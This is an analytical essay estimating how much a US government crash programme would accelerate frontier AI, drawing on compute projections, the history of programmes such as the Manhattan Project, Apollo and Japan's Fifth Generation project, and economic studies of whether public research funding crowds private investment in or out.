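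Later data suggest that 7.4 gigawatts is too low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Microsoft's planned Fairwater site at 3.3 gigawatts and about 5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 660 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 274 watts in Berg and Ho's estimate. At Fairwater's rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts, most of the 20–30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate programme should pass 9 gigawatts by 2029, and had 0.3 gigawatts running at its main site in April 2026.

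Building a single site of that size by the end of 2027 therefore seems infeasible. The project could instead spread the training run across many data centres that already have power, but chips located in different states would then have to work together on the same model, which adds points of failure.

### How many years the project gains

Berg and Ho describe the result as about two years ahead of schedule, with training compute growing fourfold a year. A possible starting point is xAI's Grok 4, which still has the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run dates from mid-2025, and companies have probably done larger ones since. If the trend has continued, the largest would now be around 4 to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

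The table uses Grok 4 as the starting point and shows how much sooner a national project would reach each size if it did so at the end of 2027.

| Size of the project's run | Years gained if compute grows 4-fold a year | Years gained if it grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Two years is therefore near the top of the range. Epoch AI now measures fivefold growth, so a little over one year is a better estimate.

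Even this comparison favours the national project, because ordinary training runs use only part of one company's chips. xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by the end of 2025 its two Memphis data centres held about 550,000. The national run would use nearly every AI chip in the country for 100 days, leaving few for experiments or paying customers. A company could also train a much larger model if it stopped all its other computing work for three months.

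### Pooling chips without buying more

A more modest version avoids this problem. Berg and Ho also consider a project that merges the companies' chips but devotes the same share of them to its largest run as companies do now. They estimate that this compute consolidation would give the largest developer 4–5 times as much compute. At fourfold yearly growth:

log(4.5) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.1 years

We can now check the 4–5 figure against better data. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 0.6–0.7 million. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together had perhaps 15% of the world's total, or 2.4 million. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, because those companies also use the same chips to serve cloud customers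 or to select the posts and advertisements people see.

| Chips in the project | H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's | Years gained at 4-fold growth | Years gained at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.4 million | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All five leading developers | 5.8 million | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Half of the world's AI chips | 8 million | 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| All of the world's AI chips | 16 million | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

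Merging the five companies' AI laboratories would gain nine or ten months. To gain a full year, the US government would also have to take chips from cloud customers, smaller AI developers and recommendation systems. The last row is an upper limit because the government cannot requisition chips in other countries.

Putting the chips under one management would be easier than getting them to work together. The 13 large American sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15% of the H100-equivalents that customers had received by late 2025. A merged project could easily run more experiments at once across scattered sites, but scaling up its largest single run would be harder, and the table shows the size of that run.

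Companies are also doing some of the pooling themselves, so the longer a government waits, the less it gains from a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been adding chips faster than the rest of the world. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If each held 40%, even a project with every chip in the world would have only 2.5 times as much compute as either company, equal to about eight months of growth at fourfold a year.

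### What public money would add now

When Cotra wrote, an Apollo-sized budget was far beyond what any company spent on AI, but that is no longer true. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle together made $241 billion of capital investments in 2024, or 0.82% of US GDP, according to Understanding AI (2025). Their share reached 1.28% in the second quarter of 2025. Those figures include warehouses and other non-AI spending, but by 2026 Epoch AI put investment in AI chips and data centres alone at close to $1 trillion a year. That is about 3% of US GDP, nearly four times Apollo's peak share and more than seven times the Manhattan Project's, although some of the money goes to sites abroad. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) points out that the commitments also exceed the two programmes' costs in inflation-adjusted dollars.

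Adding $244 billion a year to annual spending of $1 trillion would raise it by about a quarter. If everyone got a proportional share of the chips and prices stayed the same, the gain would be log(1.25) ÷ log(4) years, or about two months.

A rough calculation suggests that the government would have more effect on the frontier by giving all of the chips to one developer than by subsidising the whole industry. If the world's stock of AI chips triples again in 2026, roughly $1 trillion would buy 32 million H100-equivalents, and $244 billion would buy about 8 million. OpenAI was on course to have nearly 7 million by the end of the year. Another 8 million would more than double its compute and put it about half a year ahead of its trend.

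A large public buyer would probably push up prices. The cost of renting AI chips has already risen by about 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. The leading companies also do not seem short of funds. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

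The original schedule has also slipped, because nobody started such a project in 2025. If the government began in January 2027 and spent $244 billion a year for three years, with chips still improving 1.3-fold a year, it could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029. If private training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach that size at about the same time. A government project would therefore have to take over private chips, not just buy its own, to get ahead.

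*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) defines a crash programme for AGI as one with roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, and describes 0.4% of GDP, then about $80 billion a year, as a realistic budget. OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A programme with ten times that, the low end of the range, would now need $500 billion a year, or about 1.6% of GDP.

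Public money could become more valuable later in the decade. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, they will depend on growth in total chip production. Investment would then have to more than double each year to keep frontier compute growing fourfold a year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, each government-funded doubling would gain a year instead of six months. But the government would be adding to an industry that already spends a trillion dollars a year, so a doubling would cost far more than the Apollo program did.

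### Delays, wars and the step from compute to ability

Some of the work would take just as long with more chips. Before a very large training run, developers test their methods at a series of smaller scales, and each test has to finish before they can plan the next. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. The project they describe would go from a training run the size of Grok 4's to one 400 times larger in two and a half years, whereas companies would normally manage a 30- to 60-fold increase in that time. If the extra tests took six months, they would cancel out between a quarter and a half of the time the project saved.

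A government is also most likely to start a crash programme when chips are hardest to get. Berg and Ho give the example of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. War might persuade Congress to fund the project while preventing Nvidia from supplying it. A DX rating would put the project ahead of other American customers, but it could not replace the lost factories. The government could still pool the chips already in the country, so a war would affect the estimates for consolidation less than those for new purchases.

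These gains are all in raw compute, and the gains in ability could be smaller. If compute grows fourfold per year, ordinary training runs would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. A project run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 12 times larger, which is a lead of 1.8 years. If algorithms also improve threefold per year, that lead falls to one year, and the gain from merging the five leading developers falls from ten or eleven months to six. These reductions assume that the extra chips don't also speed up the search for better algorithms.

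The value of a year's lead depends on how much compute transformative AI requires, which nobody knows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports two objections to Cotra's method: the biological comparisons may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence, and new algorithms could make the estimates obsolete. Her own estimates also vary widely. Three of them start from the speed of the human brain but differ in how long a task the model must learn from, and their typical values are 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP. These figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year after that, the national project's training run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, compared with 3 × 10³¹ for an ordinary run. If the lowest estimate is right, the project would have enough compute for transformative AI at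 the end of 2027, and the companies would have not quite enough. If either of the other estimates is right, both would fall far short.

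## What earlier government technology programmes suggest

A government with enough chips for a national AI project would still have to recruit researchers, choose among technical approaches and fund the work for years. Past programmes offer some evidence of how well governments do this. Analysts usually start with a reference class, a set of past technologies that resemble advanced AI in some way, and count how often the government led the work. That share is a base rate, a starting estimate to adjust for whatever is special about AI. It shows who led the work but not whether government involvement sped it up. Estimating the effect on speed requires looking at individual programmes and guessing when each technology would have arrived without them.

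### How often the US government led

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* compiled 35 American innovations in five reference classes for the workshop on AIR-10, the AI system that would make algorithmic research ten times faster. It counted as government-led only the innovations that met the workshop's strict definition of a US-led project.

| Reference class | Which cases it includes | Led by the US government | Why AI might follow or depart from the pattern |
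|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies with many uses and effects across the economy | 40% | Large profits attract companies |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult technologies that a serious field set out to build | 63% | Uncertain payoffs deter companies |
| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Both companies and governments want them |
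| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years they ran | 78% | Governments have more money than any one company |
| Past AI advances | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% | Companies already lead and may keep doing so |

Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes, so the estimate depends largely on which class is chosen. The starting point is 78% if AGI is treated as a megaproject and 23% if it is treated as the next AI model. Workshop participants could use an interactive tool to weight the classes themselves. With equal weights, the tool gives 59%, with a 90% confidence interval of 21–88%. The participants' average was 34%, so most of them must have thought that AI differs from the historical cases in ways that favour companies.

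One such difference concerns megaprojects, the class that participants named most often when explaining why they had raised their forecasts. Governments led most megaprojects partly because nobody else could afford them, but private companies are already paying for AI megaprojects. OpenAI alone expected to spend more on compute in 2026 than 0.1% of US GDP, which is about $30 billion today.

A separate base-rate study addresses whether the US government will control the first AGI. It uses Anderson-Samways's earlier list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, but applies a looser test, under which the government has to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. By that test, the government controlled 7.7 of the innovations, or 28%. The fractions come from shared inventions, such as the electronic computer, which counts as one-third government-controlled.

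The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects whose cost, as a share of the economy, would equal more than a billion dollars today, and 24% for cheaper ones. Counting each expensive project three times, because frontier AI is expensive, raises the overall rate to 31%. The study found no clear decline over time, although one workshop participant thought government-led projects had become rarer since the Cold War.

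These differences depend on very few cases. Only eight of the projects were expensive, and reclassifying one peacetime innovation would raise the peacetime rate from 19% to 28%. Some classifications are debatable. The study treats the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government. It classes the decoding of the human genome as outside government control, even though the US government started and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The workshop's list leaves that project out because it was international.

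The workshop's figures are higher partly because they exclude foreign inventions. The older list includes the automobile, which German engineers invented and which the US government had no chance to control. Each such case lowers the US government's share but is not evidence about its role in American technology.

Both lists also contain only technologies that somebody finished. This suits the workshop's question of who would build AIR-10, but it would badly distort an estimate of how fast governments work, because the lists leave out programmes that spent ten years on a dead end.

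### The bomb, the Moon and the energy crisis

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares two famous successes with the less successful federal effort to develop energy technology. Stine wrote it for the Congressional Research Service when some members of Congress wanted a new Manhattan Project for energy.

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the work, and the first test took place in July 1945, only two years and seven months after final approval. Nobody knew which way of producing bomb fuel would work best, so the project built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium reactors in Washington State at the same time. It had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, compared with an original estimate of about $148 million that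 ran only to 1944. Few normal programmes would keep their funding after such an overrun, but in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department unlimited funding without knowing what the money was for.

Apollo had a similarly definite goal. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space. American astronauts first landed on the Moon in July 1969 and last landed there in December 1972. Funding for both programmes rose and then fell quickly. A crash programme can evidently bring one milestone forward without permanently raising the rate of progress.

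Between 1975 and 1980, after the Arab oil embargo, the US government spent an average of about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology. This was about the same as Apollo's annual average and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war", but the results disappointed most observers. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that industry considered too risky. The programme ended in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had shown little interest in it.

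Stine's explanation is that the bomb and the Moon landing each had a single concrete goal and one customer, the government. Energy technology had to be clean, commercially viable and varied enough to reduce dependence on any one source, and private buyers decided whether it succeeded. AGI looks more like energy, because companies and consumers buy most AI and experts do not agree on what would count as AGI. A government could choose a narrower target, such as passing the AIR-10 test, but a system that passed would not necessarily be useful for anything else.

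### Britain's cuts and the AI race of the 1980s

Governments have already tried both withdrawing from AI research and competing with each other in it. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a critical survey of AI for the Science Research Council, which funded university science. He argued that programs that worked on small puzzles would fail on realistic problems, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. Public support then shrank, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

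Lighthill was right about many of the methods of the time, but the cuts also hurt researchers who were trying different ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who studied neural networks at Edinburgh in the 1970s, struggled to get funding in Britain and moved to the United States. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. The cuts probably weakened Britain's position in AI more than they slowed progress worldwide, because people and ideas could move to a country that still funded research.

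Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that reasoned by logic and used many processors at once. The project gave Britain a reason to resume funding AI research. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its ten-year budget at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

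This was a fairly small project, but foreign governments and companies took it very seriously. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, started Strategic Computing in 1983 with about $1 billion over ten years. Britain's Alvey programme began the same year and spent about £350 million over five years, roughly £200 million of it from the government. ICL, Bull and Siemens, the leading British, French and German computer makers, opened a joint research centre in Munich, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*. The American and British programmes together cost more than three times as much as the project they were responding to, although both countries would probably have spent some of this money anyway.

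The Japanese engineers built what they had planned. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind. But few customers wanted this kind of computer. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that its purpose was basic research for the international community. By that standard it did better. A 1992 *New York Times* report, reproduced in part by Thayer Watkins, credits it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the plan the most valuable part, because it brought experts together to agree on a direction and passed their conclusions to industry.

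An agreed direction may be wrong. Today's AI runs on highly parallel chips, as the Japanese planners expected, but it learns from data instead of following hand-written rules of logic. The chips came largely from the market for computer games.

Strategic Computing was broader, funding new chips and computer architectures along with three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and a self-driving vehicle for the Army. The applications served partly to win funding. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to promise specific uses for such uncertain research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to promise them and obtained the money.

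The programme's goals then changed repeatedly, and its managers tried at least eight ways of organising it, according to *Computer technology*, a review of its history in Issues in Science and Technology. After about 1990 it was absorbed into a federal supercomputing initiative that had little to do with machine intelligence. Bureaucratic boundaries also influenced technical choices. Another Pentagon programme had a near-monopoly on military research into silicon chips, and most observers thought this was why DARPA funded gallium arsenide instead. Silicon remained the industry's standard material.

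Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel computers with the programme's support, sold 90% of them to federal agencies and defence contractors before it went bankrupt. Government purchases sustained the technology for a while but did not create a commercial market for it.

The review still calls it misleading to label the programme a failure, partly because complex technologies take a long time to mature. The ARPANET, DARPA's early computer network, grew for decades before the internet became widely known. DARPA also did well with shared infrastructure. Its MOSIS service made experimental chips much cheaper for researchers, while a scheme to buy expensive computers for AI researchers had more mixed results, according to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing’s Machine Acquisition Program*.

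Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* contrasts Strategic Computing's huge AI budget with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. Governments still helped produce this revolution in computing, though they did not pick it in advance. Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund, and the web ran on a network that had grown out of DARPA's.

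Alvey encouraged universities and companies to work together, but it did not make Britain's computer industry a serious rival to America's or Japan's. None of the three programmes delivered the general machine intelligence their supporters had talked about, and interest in AI fell sharply in the late 1980s.

These programmes were too small to be a good test of what a modern crash programme could do. Strategic Computing cost about 0.002% of US GDP a year, roughly one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. They are better evidence about whether rivalry between states can lead researchers to a missing idea, which it did not do in the 1980s.

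### Why some programmes moved faster

The main difference between the bomb project and the AI programmes of the 1980s is that the physicists already knew roughly what they had to build. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in the same month that Roosevelt gave the project final approval. Most of the remaining work was engineering on an enormous scale. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the Strategic Computing programme, suggests that many of its goals were premature. More money could not make 1980s computers fast enough for the methods that eventually worked.

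The effect of a government AGI project therefore depends heavily on whether there is already a known route to AGI. Companies have a method that keeps producing better models as they add compute and improve their algorithms. If that method leads to AGI, the situation is more like the Manhattan Project in 1942 than Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and a government could speed up progress by funding more of the same work. If something important is missing, a large project might concentrate everyone on the wrong approach. The Manhattan Project dealt with uncertainty by pursuing two bomb fuels at once. Competing AI companies already provide some of that variety, and merging them could reduce it unless the project kept rival teams.

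The government's control of scarce inputs also helped the Manhattan Project in 1942. No company had bomb fuel to sell, and the government could divert factories, metals and labour from the rest of the war economy. When copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make coils for its magnets. A US AI project would start without that advantage, because private companies own most of the AI chips.

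A government AI project would also need the industry's researchers. The war gave physicists a strong reason to join the Manhattan Project, and many had fled the regime they feared would build a bomb first. AI researchers already have well-paid jobs working on the same problem. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, workshop participants worried that employees would respond to nationalisation by resigning in protest or moving to a foreign competitor. One pointed out that military control might exclude foreign nationals, who make up much of the leading laboratories' staff. A project that lost many of these people could progress more slowly than private companies, even if it had more chips than any of them.

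The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. It protected the Manhattan Project from congressional questions and made its funding more secure, but Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes or building on results. The internet spread partly because DARPA let universities use and improve its network. The leading AI companies already keep their best methods to themselves, so much of this harm already exists. A merged project would let their researchers share ideas, which could speed up work inside it, but everyone outside might learn even less than they do now.

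### Would state management slow AI down?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2026 column for The Free Press that the United States should not nationalise AI. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he thinks this would hand the lead to America's competitors. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state has far more control over the economy. Top researchers can earn tens of millions of dollars, which government salaries cannot match. Governments also have a poor record with advanced software at scale. Cowen thinks government-style procurement would destroy the companies that drive progress.

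In the closing passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen also says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He recommends faster private development, careful military procurement and some old-fashioned anti-war scepticism about the US government.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* adds that nationalisation would replace trial and error with reviews, licences and compliance rules. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and a state monopoly would make it harder for the next unknown company to overtake them.

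The history of Strategic Computing gives this side some support. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe how DARPA, which prided itself on its lack of red tape, took eight months to settle the terms of a contract for a history of the programme. Several contractors stood between the agency and the historians, and one replaced another during the negotiations. Writing a book is not the same as training a model, but Roland says the experience gave the historians sympathy for the computer researchers, who had dealt with similar layers of bureaucracy.

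However, the case against nationalisation is weaker as an argument against all government management. The government planned and paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but not everyone who worked on them was a civil servant. DuPont built the plutonium plant, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and private companies built the lunar spacecraft. None of the workshop's 35 innovations involved the kind of nationalisation Cowen opposes, in which a government laboratory takes over a private project midway. The most common forms of government-led project were consortia and private contracts.

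Cowen's comparison also assumes that private investment will continue. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the companies have already failed financially by the time the government steps in. In that case, even slow public laboratories might make faster progress than if the researchers scattered and the data centres closed.

Sébastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposes a middle course in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Operation Warp Speed was the American programme that helped companies develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Laye thinks a Manhattan Project for AI is infeasible because the talent is already in private laboratories. He wants the government to define AIR-10, set tests for it, fund some ambitious research, coordinate compute and protect companies from spies. He is certain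 that AIR-10 would arrive within a year if the government did this.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, accelerated a product whose basic design already existed. Moderna began testing its vaccine in people in March 2020, two months before the programme started. Government orders then let companies manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed a financial risk that would otherwise have caused delay. AI companies already spend enormous sums before they know how good a model will be, so a similar guarantee would change less. A similar programme for AI would probably help most where the government causes the delay, as in approving power lines, or where companies cannot do the job alone, as in stopping foreign spies.

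In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner called for an Operation Warp Speed for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Funding alignment would not necessarily bring AGI closer.

Neither side has an example of the same technology developed both with and without the state. No private company was trying to build an atomic bomb or land people on the Moon, so those programmes cannot show whether a government would be faster than companies that are already trying. The sequencing of the human genome comes closest to a direct comparison. The public project had been running for eight years when the company Celera started a competing project in 1998 with a faster method, and the public project then brought its schedule forward. The two groups announced their drafts together in June 2000. But Celera had used the public project's data, so it is unclear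 how long either would have taken alone.

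## Statistical studies of public research money and government purchasing

Studying a single programme rarely reveals what would have happened without it, so economists try to estimate this by comparing hundreds of companies, industries or places that received different amounts of public money. The main difficulty is that governments often choose to fund fields that are already growing and companies that are already doing well, so progress can follow public money even where the money had no effect.

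Public money crowds in private money when it leads companies to spend more of their own on research, perhaps because a government-funded discovery makes further work profitable. It crowds out private money when companies spend less, either because the government pays for work they would have funded anyway or because it hires the engineers they needed. Total research spending can still rise when there is crowding out. If a government spends $100 million and companies cut back by $40 million, the total rises by $60 million.

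### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

The study closest to AI is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which covers Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. Police forces hire these companies to analyse video from street cameras, which gives the companies access to far more pictures of faces than they could collect themselves. A company can then use the pictures, or an algorithm trained on them, to build commercial products such as a system that tracks shoppers around a store. The researchers asked whether this access led to more commercial products, or whether police work used up the staff who would have developed them.

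The researchers identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and matched them with a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. To measure output, they counted the new software and major upgrades that each company registered with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer, with a median accuracy of only 72%.

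Companies with contracts were older and had more money than companies without them, which would have made a comparison misleading. The study therefore compares two groups that both won police contracts. In one group, 387 companies got their first police contract in a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per person. In the other, 532 companies got theirs in a prefecture with few. Both groups gained income, prestige and official contacts, but the first gained much more data. The study measures how much each company's output changed after its contract and compares the two groups.

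After three years, the companies with more data had released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20.2% increase over the level before the contract. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The companies with more data had also released 2.9 more products for government use, which Beraja and colleagues put at a 51.9% increase. Any crowding out of commercial work was therefore smaller than the benefit of the data.

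Heavily monitored cities are also richer, so companies there might have found more customers anyway. But the results changed little after controlling for local income, the value of the contract and the tasks it required. They also changed little when the analysis left out Beijing and Shanghai, or included only companies that won their first contract outside their home province, where they probably had fewer political connections. The two groups had also been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts. A company that was about to improve for some unrecorded reason might still have won a better contract, but the timing makes this explanation unlikely.

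The 1.9 products are the effect of the extra data, not of having a government contract. Companies in the group with little data also released about 5.8 more commercial software products three years after their contracts, after adjusting for industry-wide trends. That larger rise is harder to interpret. It could come from the contract money, or police forces may have picked companies that were already growing.

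More software from the winners does not necessarily mean more from the whole industry, because giving data to selected companies could discourage new ones from entering the market, a possibility raised in the study. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a theoretical model in which a surveillance state's demand for AI can promote growth but also pull innovation towards the state's own needs.

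### Government venture funds

Chinese officials also buy shares in young companies through government venture funds, which seek a profit while serving the state's industrial goals. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 such funds. Because 73% of the money went through other funds before reaching a company, they followed it through as many as four layers of ownership.

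The funds invested $912 billion across all sectors in the decade to mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023, they invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. The researchers identified these companies by searching company registrations for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so much of the money probably had little to do with frontier models.

Government funds are spread more evenly across the country than private funds, which cluster in rich coastal provinces. Government funds also picked companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, the average company with private backing had produced three times more software than the average company with government backing. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023.

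Fast percentage growth is easier from a low base, so this growth is less impressive than it sounds. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The companies with private backing still had the higher total output at the end of 2023.

The evidence for crowding in comes from 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private investment. In about 71% of the cases examined, the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when it had invested through another fund, and the difference was larger for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat an official's choice as information, perhaps about which businesses future policy will favour.

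The order of investment would look much the same if government funds simply preferred younger companies and private funds waited for them to mature. The comparison between direct and indirect investment is better evidence, but officials may have reserved direct investment for the most promising companies. The study does not include companies that narrowly missed out on government money, so it cannot show how many of the funded companies would have found private investors anyway. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford SCCEI brief on the study, calls it unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost.

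Some of the growth in these funds may not have been a response to AI. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, find that government venture investment has grown rapidly since 2014 and link the shift to a reform of China's budget law. If so, the fact that government funds and Chinese AI grew together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

### Defence research and private research

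Studies of defence research deal with the selection problem more convincingly. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and on individual French companies. They relied on changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and international tension. A government that feels threatened may fund more aircraft research even if aircraft makers have no promising new ideas. If the companies then raise their own research spending, the public money is a more plausible cause. Economists call such a source of variation an instrumental variable.

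Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company. The extra private research also raised productivity, so the money did more than push up researchers' salaries. Private research in the same industry rose in other countries as well. A government that funds research to get ahead of a rival may therefore help the rival too, speeding up the field more than it widens the country's lead.

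*Does mission-oriented funding stimulate private R&D?* uses a similar method on US states from 1968 to 2017 and finds a much smaller effect. A 10% increase in defence research in a state raised privately funded research there by 1.1–1.4% over four to five years.

The two results differ less than they appear to. Defence makes up 40–60% of the federal research budget, so a 10% increase in defence research raises total federal research by only about half as much. The state-level effect would therefore roughly double if it were measured against total public research, assuming that all public research works equally well. The state-level estimate also leaves out benefits to companies in other states. Together, the studies suggest that crowding in is more likely than crowding out on average, but its size is quite uncertain.

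Weapons purchases might explain part of the effect. International tension also leads governments to buy more weapons, and companies might do more research because they expect more orders. The state-level result held when the researchers controlled for other innovation policies, including military purchases unrelated to research, so orders probably do not explain the whole effect.

### Lasting effects of the war and the Moon race

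During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities for applied research on a huge scale. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the office funded and found that the spending created clusters of technology companies across the country. High-tech employment and the founding of new companies stayed higher there until at least the 1970s. They also found that the programme permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies it had supported.

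The race to the Moon had a narrower effect. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied NASA's contractors and concluded that the programme had only modest economic effects. NASA picked companies that already had useful technology, so Kantor and Whalley needed a measure of space capability that did not depend on its choices. According to their 2023 draft, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft to list the technologies that space travel required, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already specialised in them. Those places received a windfall once the race began, and the researchers followed manufacturing there until 1992.

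The industries that benefited grew by about 35–50% in employment, output and capital, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Neither other industries in the same counties nor neighbouring counties had measurable gains. The companies grew without becoming more productive, and each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. That figure was $1.60 in the 2023 draft, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the method. According to the draft, the study excludes NASA's own laboratories, its university grants and any benefits outside manufacturing, which would include most software.

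Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas" without adding much new knowledge. This could explain some of the contrast with the wartime programme, but that programme also paid mostly for applied work. The studies also measured different things, and a programme can redirect what people invent for decades without making manufacturers more productive.

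Apollo's weak economic effects are only limited evidence that government spending would fail to speed up AI, because a government could get a particular AI system sooner even if its spending did not help other industries. Apollo reached the Moon within the decade, and the study does not estimate how long private companies would have taken.

### Applying the estimates to AI

Suppose, for illustration, that public funding for AI research rises by 10%, from $10 billion to $11 billion a year. The expected response from companies is:

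extra private spending = 10% × elasticity × existing private spending

The elasticity is the percentage change in private research for each 1% change in public research. It is 0.5–0.6 in the OECD study and 0.11–0.14 in the study of US states, although the second range strictly applies only to defence research. Companies invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, but much of that pays for serving customers rather than research, so the table includes smaller amounts.

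| Private spending that counts as AI research | Extra private spending, OECD estimate | Extra private spending, US states estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $50–60 billion | $11–14 billion |
| $100 billion | $5–6 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $0.5–0.6 billion | $0.11–0.14 billion |

The top row is not credible because it implies that one extra public dollar brings in as much as $60 of private money. The error comes from assuming that companies respond to the percentage change in public funding, however small that funding is compared with their own. If public research is 1% of private spending, raising it by 10% increases the total by only 0.1%, which companies would hardly notice.

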